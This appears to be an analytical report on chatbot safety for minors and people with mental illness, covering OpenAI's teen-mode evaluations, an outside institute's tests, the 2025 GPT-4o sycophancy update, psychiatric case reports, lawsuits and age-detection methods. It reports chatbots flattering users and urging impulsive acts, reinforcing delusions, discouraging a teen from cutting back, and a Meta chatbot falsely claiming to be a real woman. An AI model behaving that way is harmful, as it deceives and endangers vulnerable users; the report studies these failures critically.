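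OpenAI's difficult tests may also favour new models, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. Some of those failures were due to chance, so a new model will tend to do better on these cases even if it is no better overall.

This makes Sol's lower score in OpenAI's long simulated conversations about self-harm more worrying. Those tests were for users in general, not only minors, and OpenAI had chosen the cases in the same way. The drop was statistically significant. Sol also scored lower than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant on emotional reliance (0.961 vs. 0.989) and mental health (0.981 vs. 0.991), but these differences were not significant.

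OpenAI's live tests showed no such rise, but they and the simulations could both be correct. The simulated users were trying to provoke failures over long conversations, while most real conversations are shorter and about something else. OpenAI has enough users to detect even a small rise in rare failures, but it didn't report the size of its tests or the failure rates, so it is hard to tell whether the tests ruled out a problem or were too small to find one.

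### The Youth AI Safety Institute's test

The Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts when OpenAI announced the new mode, so it repeated the same prompts afterwards. The first round ran from 13 July to 17 August and the second from 25 August to 28 September, with more than 4,000 prompts in total. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives the results.

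Testers posed as teenagers with a range of problems, using accounts with stated ages of 13 to 17. They linked some of these accounts to a parent's account and mostly kept the default settings. ChatGPT generally refused to give dangerous instructions about self-harm or eating disorders, and it reliably refused explicit sexual role-play. The Institute's clinical reviewers judged many of its replies about mental health to be sound, and some to be better than its replies before the launch.

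#### Crisis referrals

ChatGPT was less reliable at sending teenagers to someone who could help. Before the tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. After the launch, ChatGPT mentioned no hotline, specific professional or general medical resource in 26% of these cases.

It had failed in 23% of prompts before the launch. The difference of three percentage points is about six prompts, which could easily be chance. So most of the problem existed before the new mode, and the totals don't show that the mode made it worse.

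There was a clearer fall in how often ChatGPT named a crisis hotline:

| Subject of the prompt | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

ChatGPT became more likely to suggest talking to a trusted adult (94%, up from 87%), which may be more useful than a phone number for some teenagers. But it used urgent language less often, and the share of its replies to these prompts that contained a question fell from nearly all before the launch to 13% afterwards. The chatbot has less information for judging how serious the situation is if it doesn't ask whether a teenager is safe right now.

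Replies also became about half as long, but their average reading level on the matched prompts rose from about eighth grade to about tenth grade. A shorter reply is probably easier for someone in distress to take in, but a 13-year-old may not understand one full of medical terms.

Chatbots can refer users to crisis resources too often. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though psychiatrists had judged that none of the prompts needed one. Teenagers who keep seeing unnecessary referrals may start to ignore them.

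According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI responded that its own, larger data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18 during the period. This doesn't settle the matter, because the number could rise if more teenagers use ChatGPT, if more of them are in distress, or if the chatbot gives out hotlines when nobody needs one. A better figure would be the share of conversations needing a referral in which the user got one.

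#### Friend-like replies

The Institute also sent 168 prompts about friendship, growing up and similar subjects from two accounts, one for a 13-year-old and one for a 17-year-old. Most replies were nearly the same before and after the launch. ChatGPT still described its own likes and interests. When a tester mentioned that friends thought the tester talked to it too much, it replied that the tester didn't have to stop.

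The Institute's test shows that ChatGPT did not consistently follow OpenAI's rules for minors, but it can't show whether this style makes anyone dependent.

The testers found no clear difference in how ChatGPT treated 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. Drug regulators often look at adolescents and younger children separately, and a chatbot company could do the same, even if it applies the same rules to both.

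#### Parental alerts

To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four teenagers in crisis, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included an explicit statement that should have worried a parent, but no parent account received an alert.

In the main tests, which ran for weeks, parent accounts received four alerts. Before the launch, one account sent 990 prompts, 541 of which called for a crisis resource. Its two alerts arrived three hours and three days after the first serious statement. After the launch, a different account sent 450 prompts, 251 of which called for a resource. Its two alerts both arrived within an hour of the testing on those subjects.

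The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a single conversation is. OpenAI offered another explanation, that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the testers "didn't wait long enough".

The Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and that none had received an alert. OpenAI's objection therefore explains only some of the missing alerts. However, the Institute did not report how many accounts were in each group, and four alerts are too few to show that account history is the cause. A new test with accounts linked for a full day would be easy to run.

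In either case, a parent who linked the accounts during a crisis could have wrongly assumed that alerts were already on, because OpenAI added the waiting period to its help page only after the Institute had shared its draft. OpenAI also announced the eating disorder alerts on 18 August but did not introduce them until 10 September.

#### Homework and time limits

The new mode was no better at stopping teenagers from having ChatGPT do their homework. Testers asked ChatGPT 80 times to complete a maths or history assignment. With Study Mode off, the new homework reminder appeared 91% of the time, but ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of them.

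Even in Study Mode, there was often a button to show the answer, and a student could leave Study Hours by deleting a short prefix from a message. Fried reports that OpenAI deliberately made it possible to leave, after consulting teenagers and education experts. This seems a reasonable choice for a 17-year-old who wants help with self-discipline. It is less suitable for a parent who expects a restriction the student can't bypass, and OpenAI's launch announcement did not make it very clear which of the two it was offering.

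Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread almost 400 prompts over several chats in three hours saw none. If the reminders depend only on the length of a chat, they will do little to limit exposure for someone who keeps starting new chats.

#### Accounts registered as adults

The Institute also tested several accounts whose stated age was 19. Over seven days, testers used them as young teenagers would, with around 1,000 prompts about school, puberty and needing lifts from their parents. In some prompts, they said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this but never switched the accounts to the teen mode.

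OpenAI told Axios that its age prediction uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which users get some weaker protections. The testers stopped after one week, so they don't know whether the system would eventually have switched the accounts. But two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old who has already given their age, and the company could apply the full protections while it checks.

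#### The rating, its limits and its funding

The Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, the worst of its five ratings, and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it was safe. The Institute bases its ratings on how severe and how likely a harm is. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that a severe harm occurring at a meaningful frequency determines the overall rating, even if the product does well elsewhere. It also sets a minimum of 95% for detecting clear signs of a crisis, and ChatGPT missed it for suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and psychosis and mania.

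A demanding threshold makes sense when a missed crisis could lead to a death. The testers saw missed referrals, not deaths or injuries, so the rating also depends on a judgement about how such failures would affect real teenagers. It doesn't show that ChatGPT harms teenagers more than it helps them. The Institute had already given ChatGPT the same rating for mental health support in November 2025, so the new rating isn't evidence that the new mode caused harm.

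The comparison between the two rounds has a serious weakness because the model changed as well as the mode. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models on 6 August, in the middle of the first round. The drop in hotline referrals could come from the new model, the new mode or both, and the Institute acknowledges that it can't tell which. It could have separated the two effects by testing teenage and adult accounts on the same days.

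The Institute also did not measure how well its graders agreed with one another. This matters more for judging whether a reply sounds too much like a friend than for judging whether it names a hotline, which is fairly obvious. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the testers did not try voice mode, which could affect teenagers differently from text.

Some of the Institute's money comes from the industry. Common Sense Media lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among its funders, and says it has full control over its results. Common Sense Media (2026) had also joined OpenAI in January to support a proposed California law on children's use of AI. The harsh rating does not suggest that these ties made it reluctant to criticise OpenAI. However, one of its funders, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, and an advocacy group may be inclined to look for failures. The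 detailed results are more useful than the rating because other researchers can try to repeat them.

### Why the company's scores and the outside scores differ

OpenAI scored Sol's replies to teenagers about self-harm at 98.7%, while the Institute found that ChatGPT named no hotline in 23% of the cases that called for a crisis resource. These results are compatible because OpenAI counted replies that broke its rules, and the Institute counted replies that left out help. A reply that contains nothing dangerous but doesn't refer the teenager to anyone could pass OpenAI's test and fail the Institute's.

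They also tested different things. OpenAI tested the model without the app's additional safeguards to learn how the model behaves on its own. The Institute tested the finished app, which includes those safeguards, so a company with an excellent model could still fail if something outside the model went wrong, such as an alert that never arrived.

The results also depend on which conversations are tested. OpenAI's difficult cases came from real use, so they probably reflect how teenagers write, but they mostly cover problems that the company already knows about. The Institute's experts could include situations that OpenAI had overlooked, though their invented teenagers may be more explicit than real ones. Figures from live use, by contrast, mostly reflect users who aren't in a crisis.

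Neither organisation tested whether a referral helps. A teenager might ignore the hotline, or might already have told a parent. To find out, researchers would have to follow real users, with their consent and their parents' permission.

Simulated tests are still worth running before a company admits a new group, because they can reveal a fault early and with little effort. A company that finds a fault has good reason to wait, even if nobody knows how many people the fault would harm. Passing the test is less informative, because the test may have left out the users who would have had trouble. The Institute published its findings on 7 October, seven weeks after the launch, and has asked OpenAI for access to future products before their release. With that access, the Institute and OpenAI could agree in advance on the prompts, how long to wait for alerts and what counts as a failure.

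## Harm observed after chatbots reached the public

A company can test a chatbot only with the kinds of users and conversations it has thought of. After general release, other people start using it, some of them for hours a day. Reports of harm then come from doctors, journalists, bereaved families and the company's own data. These reports can reveal harms that the tests missed, but they seldom show how common those harms are. Drug regulators have systems for collecting such reports, but a 2025 Psychiatric Times article based on a search of academic databases and news stories reported no known systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots.

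### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before release. The last was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at how they responded.

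| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and amount of use | Users seemed to like it |

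None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it had not made their work part of the release process. It launched the update despite its testers' unease because the A/B results were good and users liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was especially poor evidence because it measured something close to what the training had rewarded. OpenAI had added users' ratings as a training signal, and people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

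By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong with the updated model. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the rate was the same in April, about 350,000 people with these signs used ChatGPT that week, though not all of them will have talked to the updated model. OpenAI did not report whether any of them got worse.

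A separate stage for people with mental illness would have caught the problem only if someone had read the conversations. The update would probably have passed again if OpenAI had judged it by ratings. A psychiatrist reading 50 transcripts would have had a much better chance of noticing the problem. OpenAI needed vulnerable users only to find out how much harm sycophancy does to someone who is already unwell. It could have discovered the sycophancy itself without them, since the problem affected users in general and the company's own testers had nearly found it.

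OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, announce even small updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Volunteers who want to give feedback probably include few people in a crisis. Its most useful promise was to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI did not say how bad the behaviour would have to be, so this falls short of a stopping rule. When it released GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, good live results again outweighed a warning from another kind of test.

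### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gave the company's first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, as Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* notes. The last column applies OpenAI's percentages to that number.

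| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because some people show more than one sign, so they shouldn't be added up.

The estimates could easily be far off. OpenAI compares detecting these users to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 5,000, about 160,000 of the 560,000 people in the first row would be there by mistake. The system also misses people who are ill but don't reveal it to ChatGPT.

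Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. In the US government's annual survey on drug use and health, about 5% of adults report having seriously thought about suicide in the past year. Among 800 million users, many will be suicidal in any week, whatever the chatbot does. Some will turn to it because they are suicidal, and it may help them. A person who becomes emotionally attached to ChatGPT may also have been lonely long before.

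To estimate the chatbot's own effect, OpenAI could randomly give similar users different versions and compare how many in each group show signs of distress. If 0.07% of users normally show such signs, it would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, or about 400,000 to detect a 25% increase. Either is feasible for a company of this size. The comparison would still need some follow-up outside the app, because a warmer model might lead people to mention symptoms they already had.

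#### Scores before and after the fix

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, on 3 October 2025 after working with more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the 15 August version on deliberately difficult cases. A score of 1 would mean no reply broke the company's rules.

| Subject | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
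| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, user's intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The tests in the first two rows did not exist when OpenAI released the August version, which broke the company's rules in nearly three quarters of the difficult cases about psychosis and mania. OpenAI could have found this out before release without involving patients, because clinicians could have written similar cases.

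The improvement is probably real, but these scores may exaggerate it because OpenAI used the same detailed guides to train the model and to test it. When clinicians compared more than 1,800 replies, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. By OpenAI's automatic grading, failures in the first row fell by 90%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they have different starting points, but the clinicians' figure suggests that many bad replies remained. The clinicians also disagreed with one another in roughly a quarter of cases.

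OpenAI estimates that bad replies in real conversations about these subjects fell by 65% to 80%. It did not measure whether users were better off.

### Psychiatric records and case reports

The largest study of patients comes from Denmark. Researchers searched more than 10 million clinical notes for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", along with 20 variant spellings that ChatGPT had suggested. The notes came from the health records of 53,974 people who had at least one contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. Two researchers independently read the notes that matched and settled their disagreements by discussion.

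The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. For 38 of them, the notes were compatible with the chatbot having harmed the patient's mental health. The most common problem was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidality or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Another 32 patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

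The 38 cases can't be turned into a rate because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. Only about 1 patient in 430 had notes that mentioned one. Far more patients surely used one, since half were 27 or younger. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. Mentions rose over time, but he thinks staff awareness explains part of the increase.

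The researchers also couldn't tell what would have happened to the 38 patients without a chatbot. Østergaard still says we know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This seems reasonable as advice to be careful, but the records don't show how large the risk is, or whether it outweighs the benefit to patients like the other 32.

Case reports give more detail about how a chatbot might make an illness worse. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to a London emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. In excerpts from his conversations, the chatbot appears to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. The chatbot was not the main possible cause of his illness, because he had also taken a substance that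 can bring on mania.

In a second case, psychosis came before heavy chatbot use. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report on a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Six weeks after starting medication, he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have helped to keep the delusion going, or he may have talked to it so much because the treatment wasn't working.

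Reviews that pool such reports have the same weakness. The 35 "cases" in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* are not all patients, since they include a 2005 experiment on long-term relationships with computers and a 2018 study of Wysa, a mental health app. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, the 119-paper review from August 2026, found that problematic use is associated with symptoms of mental illness, but the association doesn't establish which came first. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the case evidence can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that they cause or worsen psychosis.

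An early stage for patients with psychosis would probably have revealed cases like these if it had lasted long enough and clinicians had asked about chatbot use at each visit. If chatbots harm 1 in 100 such patients, a clinic following 300 of them would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A week would be too short. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, with no single moment when the risk appears. Researchers would also need a comparison group, because some patients relapse anyway.

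### Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers

#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, many of them created by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had talked intimately with its chatbots for months. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, reports that the suit also named the company's two founders and Google, its financial backer. Garcia alleged that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and that the platform caused her son's breakdown and death.

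Character.AI argued that the US constitution protected what its chatbots wrote as free speech. Google said it had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. According to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent, Character.AI agreed early in 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's. As a result, no court decided whether the chatbots caused the boy's death.

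Soon after Garcia sued, reporters at Futurism found many chatbots on Character.AI devoted to suicide, including some that romanticised it, although the company said the platform was safe for users aged 13 and over. Adult testers posing as 14-year-olds could have found these chatbots, or sexual role-play, in an afternoon, without involving any children. The effects of months of attachment are harder to test for. To detect them, a separate stage for teenagers would have had to last at least that long, with someone outside the app monitoring how they were doing.

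#### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. According to their complaint, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and came to confide in it. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, helped him plan his death and discouraged him from turning to his family. They also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market, and that no one intervened even though the company's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

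OpenAI denies responsibility. In its reply to the court in November 2025, it wrote that he had shown signs of serious risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, including by getting around its safeguards. Both sides could be right about much of this, because a chatbot can repeatedly refer someone to a helpline and still give dangerous replies in between.

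On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It could have learned this before release from simulated conversations. By October it had built a test from long, difficult conversations and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on it.

A trial that counted deaths would have been impractical. Roughly 10 in 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year, so researchers would have needed to follow about 235,000 teenagers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Letting such a trial run while teenagers died would also have been indefensible. Flagged messages could have given an earlier warning, as blood samples could have with the arthritis drug benoxaprofen. A stage with a few thousand teenagers, in which trained staff read every flagged conversation and could contact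 the family, would have had a fair chance of showing that ChatGPT's replies were failing some of them. The staff might also have helped those teenagers directly.

OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 while facing what ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) calls a string of lawsuits over young people. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against the company on 14 October. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The number of suits is poor evidence of how common the harm is, because it also depends on how many people use ChatGPT and how willing lawyers are to take the cases.

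### The death of an older man who used a Meta chatbot

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, had been cognitively impaired since a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. In March 2025 he set out for New York to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta had created for its Messenger app. He fell on the way to the train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

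Reuters reported the case in August 2025, after his family shared the conversations. The chatbot had flirted with him, repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and given him an address. Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real.

He made the trip because he believed that someone was waiting for him, though the chatbot did not directly cause his fall, which could have happened on any trip. The app carried a notice that the messages were AI-generated. That may be enough for most adults, but a person with memory problems can forget the notice or trust the chatbot's assurances instead.

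A very small stage would probably have exposed this danger. Suppose that one in five people with a similar impairment would come to believe that the character was real. A test with only 14 of them would have given Meta a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once, with carers present to stop anyone leaving to meet her. Meta could also have discovered that the chatbot falsely claimed to be human by asking it. Testing with impaired users would have shown why that claim was dangerous even with the notice.

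### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI is a rare example of a company taking access away from a group that already had it. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chatbot conversations for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, it limited minors to two hours of these conversations a day and gradually reduced the limit to zero. Minors could still create one-off stories and videos on the platform.

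Four weeks is a short time for someone who talks to a chatbot for much of the day. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) mentions reports of teenagers using Character.AI for up to seven hours a day. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* describes a Berkeley bioethics professor who feared that losing access could itself put some minors at risk of self-harm, and who asked California to issue a public warning. The concern had some basis, since Megan Garcia's son had become despondent when she took away his phone, and she later thought he had been suffering from something like withdrawal and grief.

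The evidence about what happened next is mostly anecdotal. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* quotes a teenager on Reddit who "cried over it for days". In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users supported limits for minors and a ban on sexual content, but described a total ban as the loss of something that had helped them cope. They asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. People who write about losing a chatbot are probably those who miss it most, since teenagers who slept better or saw more of their friends had less reason to post.

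It is also unclear how many minors stopped. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes that signing up with a false age is easy and that, anecdotally, young people still get in. Others may have moved to a different chatbot, in which case the ban did more to shift the risk to other companies than to reduce it.

Character.AI could have learned much more from the withdrawal with little extra effort. It could have randomly assigned some minors to a four-week reduction and others to a three-month one, offered both groups support, and asked the minors and their parents how the minors were doing. The trial would have needed ethical review and parents' permission, but every participant would have been giving up the chatbot anyway. Any company that later had to reverse a stage could have used the results.

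The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, but the ban can't have been the main cause. Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, according to the chief executive's court declaration, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs, but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence about whether a financially healthier company could afford to exclude minors.

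Character.AI's adult users may now lose access as well. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told them it hoped to find a buyer to keep the platform running, and that it would otherwise wind it down. Some of those adults are probably as attached to their chatbots as the teenagers were, and a bankrupt company may have little money to help them stop.

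## Telling which users are minors or at risk

A company that opens a chatbot to one group at a time has to tell the groups apart, often with only an email address and an unverified date of birth. It can ask users for better proof of age, which reduces their privacy somewhat, but it can't use documents to find out who is about to have a psychotic episode.

### Stated age, documents and parents

Most companies start by asking users how old they are. This works for children who answer honestly, but a 13-year-old who wants the adult service only has to enter an earlier birth year. Some users never have to answer, because people can use ChatGPT and Gemini without an account (Koh, 2026, *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*). Anthropic does require an account, and it also looks for signs that a user is under 18 and disables the accounts of those it identifies.

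Identity documents are better evidence, as long as they are genuine and belong to the person showing them. OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, to check adults whom ChatGPT has placed in its teen mode. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes them within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. Still, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes how some adults resent having to hand over more personal details to correct OpenAI's mistake.

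Some adults have no ID, and a teenager may be able to borrow one. Persona compares a selfie with the photo on the ID, which makes a borrowed ID harder to use. But once Persona has verified someone as an adult, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so a teenager who passes once may never be checked again.

Parents can also identify a minor by linking their account to the child's. This is probably quite accurate for the families who do it, but it depends on the parents knowing about the account and the child cooperating. It would likely miss many of the teenagers who most need protection, such as those who turn to a chatbot because they get on badly with their parents.

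### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation software guesses a person's age from a photo without needing to identify them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main independent test. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), which NIST updated until August 2025, gives results for 33 algorithms.

NIST tests a policy called Challenge 25, which accepts anyone who looks 25 or older to the software and sends everyone else to a second check, such as an ID. The table shows the share of people accepted at each age, based on photos taken in immigration offices.

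| Algorithm | Aged 14 | Aged 17 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia-002 (lowest at 17) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| Ondato-001 (median at 17) | 1.5% | 7.8% | 24.8% |
| Hzailu-001 (highest at 17) | 24.6% | 52.2% | 71.7% |

The choice of supplier therefore matters a great deal. A wide safety margin also means more adults face a second check, as the last column shows. If the age limit is 18, the algorithm that is best at stopping 17-year-olds would send about 90% of 20-year-olds to a second check.

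The errors are also more common for some groups than for others. An Innovatrics algorithm had the lowest average error at the time, according to slides by Hanaoka (2025) in *FATE*. In the full results, it judged about 20% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or older, compared with about 1% of those born in Eastern Europe. A company that relied on it would protect some girls much less well than others.

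Newer age-estimation algorithms are more accurate. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026 the lowest error rate in the Challenge 25 test was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point. But NIST does not test the algorithms against make-up, disguises or other tricks, and it finds more errors with poorer photos. Estimating the age of a teenager who is trying to fool a phone camera in a dark bedroom is therefore harder than NIST's tests.

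Australia's government funded a trial of age checks before it barred under-16s from social media. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial, Part D* (2025) includes tests on school students with no safety margin, so the software accepted anyone it judged to be at least 16. These are the combined results for six suppliers:

| True age | Accepted as 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
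| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |

The trial left out two suppliers that did consistently badly, and including them would have made the results worse. Persona took part, but the combined figures don't show how well it did.

The Age Check Certification Scheme still concludes that age estimation works, because companies should use it only with a margin. For a limit of 18, it advises accepting people who look 21 or over, rejecting those who look under 15 and asking the rest for other evidence. For a limit of 16, few younger children get through if the software accepts only people it judges to be at least 19 or 20.

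That is reasonable, but it means facial estimation mostly settles the easy cases. It cannot reliably separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, and people close to the age limit are the least likely to have a passport or driving licence to hand. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group whose chair had resigned from the trial's advisory board, was more critical. Its *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* argues that the evidence contradicted some claims the trial had made in June 2025.

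### Predicting age from behaviour

Age prediction avoids asking every user for a photo. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published when the company began introducing its system in January, lists the signals the system uses, including the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and how use changes over time. The current help page also lists the general topics the user discusses.

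Other services can draw on outside records. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial, Part E* mentions electoral enrolment, school year, purchases and email metadata. Being on the electoral roll is strong evidence of adulthood, much stronger than chatting at two in the morning, which might make a depressed teenager who can't sleep look like an adult.

There is very little public data on how well this works for chatbots. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. The same report estimated about 100 million weekly users under 18, so a 12% error rate would leave about 12 million of them in the adult service.

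That figure is meaningful only alongside the share of adults whom the system mistakes for minors, because any such system can catch more minors if the company lets it misclassify more adults. OpenAI had published neither figure when it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. It is also not known how many minors get back out of the teen mode.

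OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) that it would apply the under-18 experience whenever it was not confident of someone's age. This is hard to reconcile with the test accounts registered as adults that stayed in the adult service for a week after their users had said they were 13.

### How errors mix the groups

Suppose a service has a million accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. If its age prediction detects 80% of the minors and misclassifies 5% of the adults, it would miss 20,000 minors and treat 45,000 adults as minors.

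| | Placed in teen service | Placed in adult service |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| 900,000 adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |
| Total | 125,000 | 875,000 |

The adult service still has 20,000 minors in it, and 36% of the people in the teen service are adults. That share is high because adults outnumber minors nine to one overall, so misclassifying even a small fraction of them puts many adults in the teen service.

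This annoys the adults and is also a problem for staged expansion. If a chatbot harmed 1% of minors and no adults, the company would measure a rate of only 0.64% in its teen service, because many of the users there would be adults. The teen results would also leave out the 20,000 minors in the adult service, who may well differ from the others, for example because they lied about their age to get features that the teen service lacks.

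A company could let misclassified adults prove their age. If 80% of them did so, 9,000 would remain, making up about 10% of the teen service's users. The company could also study a smaller group of teenagers whose ages it has confirmed, with permission from them and their parents. That would keep misclassified adults out of the results, although families who agree to take part may be more attentive than most.

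### Why illness and crisis are harder to detect

Age changes predictably, and a user who has turned 18 stays an adult, but mental health can change repeatedly. Someone with bipolar disorder may be well when they sign up, manic in March and well again by summer, so a mental health check at sign-up would have to be repeated indefinitely. People also have reasons to hide a diagnosis, and someone with a delusion often doesn't believe that they are ill.

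False alarms are also a bigger problem, because these conditions are much rarer than being under 18. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% of users a week, 700 people in the illustrative service would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector with the same error rates as before would find 560 of them, but it would also flag almost 50,000 other users. About one in 90 of the people it flagged would be among those 700. For half of its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 1,800 of the other users.

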